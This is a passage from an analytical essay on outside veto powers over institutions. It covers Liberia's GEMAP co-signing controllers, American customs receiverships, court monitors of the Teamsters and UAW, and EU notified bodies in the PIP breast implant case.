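If the port authority needed spare parts, the managing director had to get the agreement of the controller, the foreign expert in charge of the authority's finances, before ordering them. The controller checked that the budget covered the purchase and that it followed the rules. After delivery, the staff prepared a voucher with the original invoice, the purchase order and proof that the parts had arrived. If the controller was satisfied, the controller and the managing director both signed, and the authority paid by cheque. Later the controller compared the bank statement with the approved cheques to look for duplicates. According to Dod and Nelson, the usual grounds for refusal were missing papers, photocopies in place of originals, invoices that looked fraudulent, and requests that were unreasonable, over budget or against the board's policy.

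At Roberts International Airport, the general manager let the controller co-sign only at the last step, when someone requested the cheque. By then, a refusal could not stop the purchase and would only leave the supplier unpaid. The manager ordered a generator for his own house and had it installed without the controller's approval. Under a new managing director, the controller signed before an order went out.

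The adviser at the Bureau of the Budget had too little time for each decision. She approved allotments, which release money to a ministry before it can spend any. She handled a thousand a month, or nearly fifty per working day, and spent several hours a day on them. If that means four hours, she had about five minutes for each. She could not investigate anything that the papers did not show, so she mostly sent back requests that lacked a justification. Ministries learned from this and submitted far fewer incomplete requests. But a voucher can have all the right documents and signatures and still be fraudulent, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and five minutes is not long enough to detect that.

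### What changed in each institution

USAID's advisers had co-signing authority at four state enterprises and at the Bureau of the Budget, which became part of the Ministry of Finance in 2008. Other advisers did not have this authority. USAID commissioned two foreign and three Liberian evaluators to assess the results. They read the programme's documents, held interviews and focus groups, and visited offices in spring 2010 to see whether the new systems were running. The table combines their findings with those of the 2008 assessment.

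| Institution | Co-signature | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum company | Yes | Customers evaded fewer fees | Spending was still very wasteful in 2008 |
| Port authority | Yes | Customs paperwork took under two days, down from seven | Reports of fraud persisted, and a privatisation tender broke the agreed procedure |
| Airport | Yes | The controller approved orders in advance | The register of assets was unfinished |
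| Forestry authority | Yes | New rules for logging concessions, with income heading for $12 million a year, up from $551,000 | Irregularities over concessions continued |
| Bureau of the Budget | Yes | The government presented budgets on time for the first time in decades | Ministries still supplied unreliable figures |
| Mining ministry | Briefly or never | Better terms from foreign mining companies | Auditors complained of unexplained spending |
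| General Services Agency, which manages public property | No | Tracking fuel saved about $9.5 million in a year | Other agencies resisted its control over their purchases |

The evaluators concluded that GEMAP worked overall, but wrote that there was "essentially no data to show what was accomplished". The official indicators were mostly counts, such as the number of people trained and offices assisted. The target was to train 700 officials over the life of the project, and the contractors trained 771 in the first half-year. The monitors counted the same ten offices twice a year and reported twenty. Nobody kept a useful count of the vouchers that controllers rejected, which would have been the most direct measure of the co-signature's effect. The evaluators therefore based their favourable verdict on interviews and on systems they could see running.

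Some of the changes are easy to trace to the co-signature. The controllers thought their signatures mattered less than the rules and manuals they wrote, but they could not have imposed the rules without the power to refuse payment. They made the state enterprises pay salaries into bank accounts instead of in cash, which made it harder to pay workers who did not exist. They cut petty cash funds and demanded receipts. Ministries had once given favours at the Bureau of the Budget to get their allocations released, and Dod and Nelson believe this stopped completely.

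Co-signatures could not prevent much of the suspected fraud at the port authority, which involved customers who avoided fees, because an official who lets goods through the gate without charging for them does not need a cheque. The controllers asked the internal auditor to investigate, but the auditor ignored them for a long time. The petroleum company's problem was that it had too much money. It had a legal monopoly on fuel imports, charged storage fees that seemed far above a competitive level, and spent the proceeds freely. A controller can refuse an undocumented purchase, but has weaker grounds for refusing a wasteful one that is budgeted and fully documented.

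### Advisers who could only advise

The mining ministry is the closest thing to a comparison. Cohen and colleagues say in one place that the programme considered requiring a co-signature there but dropped the idea, and in another that it introduced the requirement and soon ended it. The government thought a co-signature was unnecessary because a team from several ministries negotiated the mining contracts, and because the ministry did not handle cash and cheques as the state enterprises did.

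The adviser helped review 44 contracts and licences from the transitional years, and the government cancelled five. It also renegotiated a $1.3 billion iron ore agreement with ArcelorMittal. Liberia's share in the mine rose to 30%, and the company lost a five-year tax holiday and agreed to pay $15 million upfront and $3 million a year for community development. These results look at least as good as anything the controllers achieved, though the favourable account comes largely from the adviser and ministry officials. Liberia's audit commission reportedly worried that the ministry was awarding large concessions without enough transparency.

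An adviser can succeed without a veto when the government wants the same thing, and most governments want more money from a foreign mining company. The controllers, however, had to stop Liberian managers from misusing money, and a manager who was misusing it could have ignored advice. The audit commission also complained of unaccountable spending at the mining ministry, and the evaluators suggest that the lack of GEMAP-style payment controls might explain it.

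### How much of the revenue was GEMAP's doing

Government revenue rose by 135% between 2006 and 2008, but the finance minister said nobody could separate GEMAP's contribution from the effect of the new president's reforms.

Revenue at all four state enterprises grew after GEMAP's controllers arrived in early 2006. By 2007 it was 133% above its 2004 level at the port authority and 38% above its 2005 level at the airport. The controllers' effect on this growth is hard to isolate because every enterprise got a new managing director at the same time, the country was recovering from a war, and foreign embargoes on its timber and diamonds were ending. The port authority had both the largest increase in dollars and the most persistent reports of fraud, which suggests that revenue is a poor guide to how well the controls worked.

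Refusing a bad payment also saves money without raising revenue, which grew through other measures. In January 2006 the Ministry of Finance began having taxpayers pay through banks, with slips that officials could check, and its revenue rose by 37% almost at once. USAID had helped to develop this system, so some of the credit belongs to GEMAP, but the foreign signatures played no part in the increase. At the forestry authority, much of the revenue growth came from new concessions, to which the controller contributed by helping to write the tender documents.

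Surveys of corruption do not establish whether requiring the experts' signatures reduced it. Transparency International ranked Liberia 150th of 180 countries in 2007 and 97th in 2009, but it used four surveys for the first ranking and three for the second, and Cohen and colleagues call the later score suspect. On a World Bank index, Liberia rose from the 11th percentile in 2005 to the 44th in 2007. It fell to the 33rd in 2008, largely because the Bank had added a new opinion poll.

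It may not make sense to ask what share of the revenue increase GEMAP caused, because its effect may have depended on the president's reforms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revenue would have risen by 60% without the reforms, whether or not the programme existed. With the reforms, it would have risen by 100% without the programme and by 135% with it. The programme would then have added 35 percentage points under this president and nothing under an indifferent one. What we know about the controllers' work suggests that the programme's effect did depend on the president in roughly this way.

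### The president's support

Every new rule brought the controllers into conflict with senior managers, some of whom had profited from the old practices. The managing directors were powerful enough to get some controllers replaced, and the port authority had many controllers in succession. More often, President Sirleaf's support decided the outcome. Either the managing director moved to another job, or the director and the controller both lost their posts so that neither side lost face. Sirleaf chaired the committee that oversaw GEMAP, with the American ambassador as deputy, so a controller in trouble could appeal to people with the power to act.

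Most of the people the evaluators interviewed named her public support as the programme's most important contribution to better government. They also recalled times when, for political reasons, she was reluctant to step in. Monrovia's city government joined GEMAP in the programme's last year. The mayor supported it, but staff resisted looking for new sources of revenue. The second adviser there had not involved city officials in his plans, and he left within about three months.

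Controllers could also come under suspicion themselves. When the petroleum company chose its accounting software, its controller took a possible local dealer along on a training trip to South Africa. This looked like a conflict of interest and a breach of procedure, and the controller left Liberia before the end of his contract rather than face possible charges. Cohen and colleagues think that his employer, an American contractor, should have dismissed him or made sure that he stood trial. GEMAP's designers had given little thought to who would oversee the outsiders they appointed to check Liberian managers.

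### Opposition and unclear responsibility

Many Liberians saw GEMAP as an imposition. Legislators complained about lost sovereignty and refused to let the Ministry of Finance pay their staff directly into bank accounts, a measure meant to expose nonexistent workers. The evaluators blame poor publicity, saying that opponents could abuse the sovereignty argument because nobody had explained the programme. This is only partly convincing, because people who believed that foreigners could block their government's spending had understood the programme correctly. Better publicity might have persuaded more of them that the programme was worthwhile despite this.

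Critics also said that GEMAP made it unclear who was responsible for what. When a payment needs two signatures, each signatory can blame the other, and voters who dislike how the port spends its money cannot remove an American contractor's employee. The controllers' manuals helped a little by specifying who had to approve each purchase. An independent audit would have helped more, but no institution in the programme had gone through one by 2010.

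Traders and airlines told the 2008 assessors that the port, the airport and the petroleum company still served them badly, and that accountability had not spread beyond the finance departments.

### Handing back the signature

GEMAP trained 1,807 people, nearly all of them on the job. Many of the trainees did not regard this as training, which to them meant a course away from the office and a certificate. The controllers needed staff who could do a particular job immediately, so they taught only that job. They mostly worked separately, so they wrote separate manuals and chose different software. Two enterprises sent staff to Ghana to learn a package that their computers could not run. Proper courses at Liberia's public administration institute began only in late 2009, when the foreign experts were already giving up their power to sign.

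Liberian controllers took over the co-signatures in September and October 2009. They were experienced professionals, some returning from abroad, and a World Bank scheme to recruit such people had allowed an earlier handover. The offices kept the second signature but no longer needed a foreigner to provide it. The controls depended heavily on a few good recruits, because the ministries below them were still short of trained staff.

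Six months later, the evaluators saw no evidence of slippage. Businesspeople had feared that corruption would return, but those the evaluators spoke to had not noticed any increase. The report also mentions procurement corruption at the port authority, and says the forestry authority lost its head of procurement to a promotion when nobody with the right training was ready to take over. Most of the monitoring after the handover came from IBI, the contractor that had employed the advisers, which had an interest in finding that the systems lasted, though the evaluators checked some of it themselves.

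IBI then won the contract for the successor programme, which began in July 2011 with a budget of $44.9 million. Cohen and colleagues had advised that the new programme should drop co-signatures and let Liberians lead. Within months the Liberian government halted it and negotiated new terms, under which each institution would define its own problems and help design the solutions. Smith, Dalton and colleagues (2014), in *Mid-Term Performance Evaluation of the Liberia Governance and Economic Management Support Program*, found that this had not really happened. The agreements with different institutions were often identical. Junior staff liked the training, but senior officials showed little commitment, and the programme's steering committee had stopped working. Removing the foreign veto took away one cause of resentment but did not make ministers feel the reforms were theirs.

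Smith and colleagues set out to answer six questions, none of which was whether the payment controls of 2006 had survived. The evidence that the controls did survive comes from the new controllers' first six months, when USAID was still watching.

### The American customs receiverships

Liberia had been through something similar in the early twentieth century, when it was one of nine countries where American officials took over the management of public revenue, an arrangement known as a fiscal receivership. The other eight were in Latin America and the Caribbean. The receivers usually ran the customs service, most governments' main source of income, while the country kept its formal sovereignty. In theory, corruption kept revenue low, which made governments unstable. Americans were expected to collect more because they were outside local patronage networks.

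Arroyo and Maurer (2013) tested this in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, using figures for Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1899 to 1931 and leaving out Liberia for lack of data. They compared revenue in years with and without a receivership, allowing for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all of them in a given year, and changes in export and import prices. They found that revenue was lower under the Americans. In *When Interventions Fail* (Abad and Maurer, 2021), the same two economists studied customs revenue per head from 1900 to 1929, counting military interventions as well as receiverships. Revenue per head fell by about 17% in the first year of an intervention, and they report that this result holds for civilian-run cases alone. The fall was about 14% when they compared only countries that had an intervention at some point.

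One objection is that the Americans came because revenue was already collapsing. To address this, the economists looked for something that made intervention more likely but did not itself reduce revenue. Washington intervened largely out of fear of German influence, so their later paper used each country's sailing distance from Hamburg, which the Panama Canal shortened for Pacific ports. This method gave an even larger estimated fall in revenue, of about 75%. Neither that figure nor the earlier paper's main estimates of around 60% fit the histories of the individual countries, where revenue mostly just failed to rise. The safest reading is that American management did not increase revenue and may well have reduced it.

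The Dominican Republic was the exception. Rebels there had been raiding customhouses for money, and they mostly stopped once Americans were inside and gunboats were offshore. Revenue rose, but the rebels found other sources of income, and the country was back in civil war by 1912. Liberia in 2005 was similar in that much of the loss was open looting, which an outsider with real power can stop quickly. Progress after that may be slower.

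In Panama, an American fiscal agent controlled the national treasury from 1918. This was closer to a co-signature than running the customs was. President Belisario Porras circumvented the agent by borrowing $150,000 from the United Fruit Company against the banana export tax, then passing a law that let cabinet members draw money from the treasury without going through him. The agent eventually resigned in frustration. His successor let the government do much as it liked, including buying expensive new cars for the president, the cabinet and the new agent.

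Peru is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a willing leader is enough. President Augusto Leguía asked for American help and said he hoped to put an American in charge of every branch of his government. William Cumberland, an economics professor from Minnesota, got control of the customs service, a promise of weekly meetings with the president and a seat on the central bank's board. But officials he dismissed stayed at their desks and lived on bribes, and one challenged him to a duel. He left in 1924, convinced that Leguía had ruined the country's finances. Leguía had welcomed Cumberland but did not make his own officials obey him. In Liberia, Sirleaf was often prepared to do that, and managing directors lost their jobs as a result.

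The receivers had a harder task than GEMAP's controllers because they had to make a whole customs service work. Arroyo and Maurer think the receivers disrupted the service's informal ways of getting things done without replacing them with anything effective. GEMAP's experts left Liberian managers to run their own institutions and only had to refuse bad payments. That difference favours the narrower power of a veto, although GEMAP's results were never compared with those of similar countries, a test the receiverships failed.

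Abad and Maurer also found that coup attempts became slightly less likely during an intervention, but that this stability ended when the Americans left. They compare this with Afghanistan, where the United States mostly kept its people out of the government's chain of command so that Afghan officials would remain responsible for their own work. Those officials performed no better, and Americans often ended up doing their jobs.

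## The Teamsters union: court-appointed officers with power to block union decisions

The Teamsters represent truck drivers, warehouse workers and many others, and in the 1980s they were the largest private-sector union in the United States. A federal judge backed the outside officers who supervised the union, and could order it to obey and punish it for refusing. This arrangement did not rely on a president's support, which GEMAP's controllers in Liberia needed to win an argument, or on a lender continuing to offer money in return for compliance, as the IMF and the EU do in Ukraine.

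### The lawsuit and the settlement

In June 1988 Rudolph Giuliani, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, sued the union, its executive board, nineteen current and former officers, and twenty-six alleged members and associates of the Mafia. Jacobs and Cooperman's *Breaking the Devil's Pact* summarises the 113-page complaint, which alleged more than twenty murders and dozens of bombings. Mafia families had helped to choose several of the union's presidents. In return, union officials gave gangsters jobs, contracts and loans from the members' pension funds, and some of the loans paid for casinos in Las Vegas. The president of one New Jersey branch had hired someone to murder a rival.

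Prosecutors had already sent many of these people to prison without changing the union much. Giuliani therefore brought a civil case under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets a court restructure an organisation as well as punish individuals. A Justice Department manual (2007) lists removing people from their positions and appointing court officers among the available remedies. The Association for Union Democracy's *What to Know About Federal RICO Monitorship* explains that union leaders facing such a suit, or the threat of one, often accept a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces.

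Giuliani had asked for much more than a veto. He wanted one officer to review the union's appointments and spending, and a trustee to run its elections and take over the board's duties where the trustee thought it necessary. Politicians of both parties objected. Senator Orrin Hatch said the suit "smacks of totalitarianism", and the head of the main union federation doubted that a free society should treat a private institution this way. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a group of members seeking reform, opposed control by either the Mafia or the government, and asked for members to elect the union's leaders directly.

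The union settled in March 1989. Members got their direct vote, and the board kept running the union under the supervision of three court-appointed officers.

### What the administrator could block

| Officer | Powers |
|---|---|
| Independent administrator | Could veto some of the union's decisions, and judged disciplinary cases |
| Investigations officer | Investigated members and officials, and brought charges |
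| Election officer | Supervised the election of national leaders |

The administrator could veto decisions by the union's headquarters to spend money, transfer property, appoint officials or staff, or sign any contract except a collective bargaining agreement. To do so, he had to reasonably believe that the decision would amount to racketeering, further it, or help to connect the union with the Mafia.

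These grounds were narrow. The Teamsters' administrator needed some reason to suspect a crime or a gangster's involvement, so he could not stop spending that was only wasteful. By contrast, a Liberian controller could refuse a payment because an invoice was missing, and Ukraine's foreign experts can block a candidate on reasonable doubt. Payments by the Teamsters also went ahead unless the administrator stopped them, which favoured the union. His veto did not cover bargaining agreements, the union's main business, and this probably made it easier for the union's leaders to accept.

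The court-appointed officer could veto spending by the union's headquarters, but much of the money was held elsewhere. The loans to casinos had come from benefit funds, which are legally separate from the union. The Teamsters also had nearly seven hundred local and regional affiliates with money of their own. The complaint accused one national vice president of improperly drawing about $330,000 in salaries from a Chicago branch and its benefit plans, and the veto would not have stopped those payments. The veto lasted only until the union had completed its first direct election, in 1991.

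### The union goes back to court

The union's leaders soon regretted the settlement. Jacobs and Cooperman describe a legal onslaught against the court's officers. The judge, David Edelstein, responded with hundreds of orders and opinions. The most dangerous challenge came from the union's affiliates, which argued that they had never signed the decree. Some sued the officers in other courts. In January 1990 Edelstein barred the affiliates from bringing such cases anywhere but in his own court, and a federal appeals court upheld the order.

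Without this order, one sympathetic judge in another state could have stopped an investigation, and the officers would have spent their time and the union's money defending themselves in dozens of courts. The order also gave a single judge a great deal of control over a union of about 1.6 million people. Edelstein kept the case until 2000, and although the union could appeal his decisions, it could not take a dispute to another trial judge.

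### Which power did the work

Jacobs and Cooperman describe the decree as having two prongs, discipline and elections. They do not count the veto as a third, and I think that is about right.

Within a few years the court's officers had expelled dozens of officials for belonging to the Mafia, associating with its members, stealing from the union or obstructing investigations. In late 1992 an independent review board took over this work. The union could now bring charges and punish its own people, but the board did most of the investigations and reviewed the union's decisions. The board was still finding Mafia members in 2011, about twenty years after the administrator's veto lapsed.

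Expelling a corrupt official prevents all of that official's future proposals, whereas a veto holder has to catch each one separately. The veto also depended on the investigations. An invoice from a gangster's company looks like any other, so an administrator who saw only the paperwork would have had little idea what to refuse. An investigator who could question officials, and have them expelled for lying, was much more likely to find out who owned the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the investigator added real authority to the administrator's formal authority.

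The veto may still have done some good in its two years. Officials who knew the administrator would see a contract may have decided against offering it to a gangster.

Ron Carey, an outsider, won the union's first direct presidential election in 1991, and in 1996 he narrowly beat James P. Hoffa, the son of a former Teamsters president. Investigators then found that Carey's campaign had diverted union money to itself. The court's officers annulled the 1996 election, barred him from the rerun and expelled him from the union. In 2001 a jury acquitted him of lying about the scheme, but a criminal conviction requires more proof than expulsion from a union.

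A veto over spending probably would not have caught this, because the money left the union as donations to political groups, which looked like normal union spending. The election officer's staff also examined donations to the candidates, so they could see what came back to the campaigns.

Hoffa won the rerun in 1998 and two more elections by 2006. Jacobs and Cooperman conclude that incumbents are extremely difficult to defeat even when the voting is fair. Yet experts quoted in Law360's *Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down* call direct elections a key factor in keeping organised crime out. The experts could be right even if few challengers win, because an incumbent may avoid gangsters for fear of giving a challenger something to campaign on.

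Thirteen years into the government's intervention, the union federation AFL-CIO called the early investigations and prosecutions "extremely costly" in a resolution. It also complained that the government treated corruption in unions as systemic but corruption in companies as the fault of a few individuals.

### The union chooses its own overseers

Hoffa had promised to persuade the government that the decree was no longer necessary. He hired Edwin Stier to set up an anti-corruption unit inside the union. Stier had spent more than twelve years as the court-appointed trustee of Local 560, a New Jersey branch that the Genovese crime family had controlled. He had answered to a judge there, but in his new job he answered to Hoffa, the president of the union he was investigating. In 2004 Stier and his chief assistant resigned, saying that Hoffa, under pressure from corrupt officials and gangsters,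 had obstructed their inquiries into organised crime.

In 2015 the court replaced the decree with a final order. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that the government's role would shrink over five years and end in 2020, while direct elections and independent investigations would continue. TDU told members that after the transition, the union's own executive board would appoint the outside investigator and the review officer who decides disciplinary cases.

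Crooks and Liars' *DOJ Trump Puppets Helping Teamsters Get Rid Of Govt Oversight* (2026), a hostile blog post, reproduces passages from the New York Times about a case from this later period. In 2025 two Teamsters leaders resigned and each repaid $50,000 after an investigation found embezzlement and misuse of a union credit card. The outside investigator, Robert Luskin, called this an "unacceptable resolution" and criticised the board for letting them off lightly. He did not get another term when his contract ran out. The board may have had other reasons, but his successors almost certainly noticed that he was not kept on after criticising it.

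On 17 June 2026 the union and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to end most of the remaining oversight. FreightWaves' *Fed monitoring of Teamsters, started in the 80’s, is ending* reports that their proposal would end the investigator's post on 31 December 2026 and the review officer's post three years after the court's approval. The two parties argued that organised crime had long since lost its hold on the union's leadership, and that the union had spent four years building up its own investigations and audits.

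More than twenty members wrote to the court with concerns about ending the oversight, some of them about investigations that were still open. But they were not parties to the case, and the two parties, the union and the Justice Department, agreed to end it. A court can enforce a decree for decades under successive presidents, but it mostly acts when someone asks it to, and in this case it relied on the Justice Department to ask. According to the Times, a lawyer for the union had approached the deputy attorney general to negotiate the end of the oversight.

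Judge Loretta Preska granted the motion in early September. The union's announcement, *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union* (Deniz, 2026), reports that she relied partly on the review officer, a retired judge, who agreed that the union could now detect and deal with major corruption itself. Preska added that the court did not intend to monitor the union indefinitely, and that people with general concerns should take them to the union's management or to government agencies.

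The union has held nine elections since 1989, and members still have a direct vote, but that vote is a weaker check if no challenger can get on the ballot. In June 2026, Sean O'Brien won his second term as president at the union's convention, presumably because no rival had enough delegate support to force a ballot of the members.

### Other union trusteeships

The Justice Department brought its first RICO suit against a union, Local 560, in 1982 and has brought roughly twenty more since. *The RICO Trusteeships after Twenty Years* (Jacobs, Cunningham and Friday, 2004) reviewed about twenty of the resulting trusteeships and found mixed results.

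After the government won a year-long trial over Local 560, the judge appointed a trustee to run the branch until it was free of the Mafia. The trustee could make decisions himself, rather than only block what the branch's officials proposed.

Court supervision has gone much less well for New York's carpenters. The government sued their district council in 1990, and the settlement reformed its discipline, its elections and the way it allocated jobs. In June 2010 the court appointed a new officer who could veto the council's spending, contracts and appointments. The next month, the council's former head pleaded guilty to racketeering. Supervision has continued since, and in July 2026 the council sent its members a draft order that would replace the decree from the 1990 suit (NYC District Council, *Final Agreement and Order*, 2026).

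Courts backed the reforms at both Local 560 and the carpenters' council, so court backing alone is not enough. Local 560 was a single branch, and one trustee with full powers could get to know its people over twelve years. The carpenters' council covered many branches, and elected officials kept running it after the settlement. I suspect these differences mattered more than how well the decree was drafted. An outside officer needs to know what happens wherever people hand out jobs and money, and the more such places there are, the more easily the old arrangements can survive in some of them. The Teamsters had far more branches than the carpenters, which may be why even a fairly successful clean-up took so long.

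### The monitor of the United Auto Workers

The United Auto Workers (UAW) has had a court-appointed monitor, the New York lawyer Neil Barofsky, since 2021. This case involved ordinary corruption rather than the Mafia. The Nation's *The War on the UAW* reports that more than a dozen union officials and three Fiat Chrysler executives were convicted of crimes including embezzlement and tax evasion. The union settled with the government in 2020, and its members later voted to elect their leaders directly. Shawn Fain won the presidency as a reformer and in 2023 led successful strikes against the three big Detroit carmakers.

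In June 2024 Barofsky told the court he was investigating Fain for retaliating against another officer. Fortune (2024) reported that he also accused the union of stonewalling and of delaying access to documents that the decree required it to provide. According to ABC News' *Federal watchdog investigates UAW president Shawn Fain, accuses union of being uncooperative*, the union made people available for interviews, but after months of requests it had handed over only a fraction of the documents, most in the previous week. Barofsky warned he might need the court to intervene.

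He evidently got enough to continue, because several long reports followed. One of them, Barofsky (2025), examined the competing accusations of Fain and Margaret Mock, the secretary-treasurer, whom the board had stripped of many of her duties in February 2024. In November 2025, he said that the union must restore those duties and risked longer federal oversight if it did not reform, according to CBT News. In April 2026, he found that Fain and his office had deliberately made false accusations about Mock's handling of the union's investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the board had given Mock her roles back by May. Public findings and the prospect of longer supervision seem to have had much the same effect as a veto of the original decision would have had, but two years later.

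Another report came out on 25 June 2026, a few weeks before voting began in the union's election. The Straits Times' *Federal monitor says UAW head Fain abused authority; Fain denies claims* summarises its main finding, that Fain retaliated against Rich Boyer, a vice president who had resisted requests that would have benefited Fain's fiancée and her sister. Barofsky put off any decision on discipline. Fain denies the accusations and says he moved Boyer for doing a bad job. He also says Barofsky has held a grudge since 2024, when the two argued over the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza.

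The timing was awkward whichever of them is right, because Boyer was running against Fain. Publishing the report gave one candidate material to use against another, but holding it back would have denied members information relevant to their vote.

In July, Michigan Public's *DOJ investigates UAW president Shawn Fain over alleged favors, retaliation* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was investigating Fain too, and that a grand jury had subpoenaed the monitor. This gives union leaders another reason to be slow to hand over documents, since anything they give the monitor may end up with prosecutors.

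The UAW pays for its own federal oversight. CBT News' *UAW federal oversight costs top $25.3M as investigations into leadership grow* reports that the union has paid Barofsky's law firm $25.39 million since 2021, including more than $7 million in the latest year. That is about $65 for each of its roughly 392,000 working members. The union cannot dismiss Barofsky to save money or stop an investigation, which protects his independence better than the Teamsters' later arrangement did. But his firm earns more when he investigates more, and it would keep earning if the court extended his term. His opponents can easily use this to criticise him, though it does not make his findings wrong.

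UAW members re-elected Shawn Fain despite the reports. Truthout's *Shawn Fain's Victory in United Auto Workers Elections* reported in October 2026 that, with most regions counted, Fain had more than two thirds of the vote and Boyer had 14%. Only a little over 10% of members and retirees returned their ballots. Many of those who spoke to Truthout cared more about the contracts Fain had won than about quarrels at headquarters. Fain will be dealing with the monitor until at least 2027, because the monitor's term runs for at least six years from 2021, according to Snell, Noble and Ramseth's *Cost of fed oversight of UAW skyrockets as union moves from scandal*.

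## Private certifiers and auditors paid by the firms they check

The United Auto Workers pays its monitor but cannot dismiss him. A company that sells heart valves or hip joints in the European Union both chooses and pays the notified body that checks its products. Notified bodies are certifiers, usually private, that EU member states designate to assess medical devices. The company cannot legally sell a riskier device without a certificate, so the notified body has a veto over its customer's product.

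### How a device gets its certificate

Merrell needed a government regulator's agreement to sell its sleeping pill, but in the EU no regulator authorises a medical device before it goes on sale. Medium- and high-risk devices go to a notified body instead, as the European Commission (2012) explained in a reform proposal. The law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. Dental fillings are in class IIa, X-ray machines and bone screws in IIb, and heart valves, hip replacements and breast implants in III.

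Annex IX of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets out what a full review involves. The manufacturer first establishes a quality management system (written procedures for designing, buying, making and checking its products). It then applies to a notified body, which reads the procedures and audits the factory to see whether staff follow them. The notified body also reads the technical documentation, which covers the design, test results and clinical evidence, for every class III device. For most devices in the middle classes, it reads the documentation for only a sample. For some high-risk devices, a panel of outside experts gives an opinion, which is only advisory, on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

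If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it. The notified body then audits the manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also visit unannounced and test some of the products.

If one notified body refuses a device, the manufacturer might try another. Suppose each body stops 80% of bad devices, like the strong reviewer in the numerical model, and judges independently of the others. A bad device would then get through 20% of the time with one attempt, 36% with two and 49% with three. The regulation guards against this by forbidding parallel applications and making the manufacturer declare earlier refusals. But a manufacturer can ask around beforehand and go straight to the body reputed to be most lenient, so that it has no refusal to declare.

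### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company from Cologne, certified them under the directives that preceded the 2017 regulation. PIP sold around a million substandard implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). The implants contained cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the human body. Estimates of the number of women affected range from about 300,000 to 400,000.

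TÜV reviewed PIP's account of how it made implants and checked whether the factory appeared to follow it. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV's position that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. TÜV announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to make sure that inspectors saw only the approved gel. It did not test finished implants or review the company's purchasing records.

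The implant described in PIP's paperwork may well have deserved a certificate, but PIP sold a different implant. The veto covered the design and the declared process, so PIP circumvented it simply by changing what went into the product.

French health inspectors, not the certifier, discovered the fraud. They went to the factory in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants, and found the unapproved silicone. The French government immediately ordered a recall (DW, *European court rules women have little chance of compensation*, 2017).

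TÜV could have found out without cutting open an implant, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made. PIP bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill them all, so it must have filled some with something else. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence called this discrepancy obvious, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Under the 2017 regulation, notified bodies must now check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials bought for class III devices matches the number of devices made.

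### Who was liable

French courts have disagreed on whether TÜV should pay. A lower court found it liable in 2013. An appeals court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women. Medical Xpress (2018) describes the total of €60 million as a deposit towards possible compensation. The country's highest court ruled for the victims in October 2018.

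Two appeals courts then ruled differently in 2021. In February, the court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. In May, the Paris court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (Protard and Lough, 2021). But it rejected claims from women who had received their implants before September 2006, as TÜV Rheinland emphasises in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Both sides appealed, and the highest court issued four more decisions in May 2023.

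In January 2024 another court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, or at least €16,500 each on average. It held that the mismatch between gel and implants had existed since 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it. TÜV's lawyer criticised the ruling and recommended an appeal.

German courts, by contrast, rejected every claim. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 decisions dismissing claims, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher ones, and says the last German claim failed in September 2023. It says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. This summary is the defendant's own and is selective about France.

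In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German woman's €40,000 claim against a notified body. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, points out that the court did more to clarify what notified bodies have to do than to decide whether this one was liable. The court held that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether patients could claim damages would depend on national law.

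This ruling is hard to apply to PIP because TÜV only had to look at the purchasing records if it already had evidence that something was wrong, and the records were that evidence. A court will tend to clear TÜV if it starts from what TÜV was required to do, and to find it negligent if it starts from what the records showed.

TÜV has used two defences. After the 2018 ruling it called the fraud "undetectable". In a 2021 statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said that tracking down fraud was not its role under the regulations. The first defence looks weak, given the records. The second is legally much stronger, at least under the old rules, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a safety certifier to make. The law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that they cannot necessarily rely on a manufacturer's fraud as a defence if a thorough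 inspection would have uncovered it. It adds that in France they may owe damages to distributors as well as to patients.

The French courts faulted TÜV for negligence, but a government-paid certifier following the same rules might also have missed the fraud. The PIP case is therefore weaker evidence against letting firms pay their checkers than people often assume. Payment probably matters most where the rules let the checker decide how hard to look, because an inspector who demands five years of invoices without a specific reason annoys a customer who can switch to another certifier.

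Liability counteracts a certifier's incentive to please its customers, because the certifier may owe millions to people who never hired it. But this effect is slow and unreliable. TÜV was still contesting payments fourteen years after the recall, and a woman's chance of getting any money depended heavily on which country's courts heard her case.

### Too few certifiers

The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. The 2017 regulation required them all to reapply under stricter rules and required manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence. It also applied to devices already on sale, so thousands of certified products needed new certificates.

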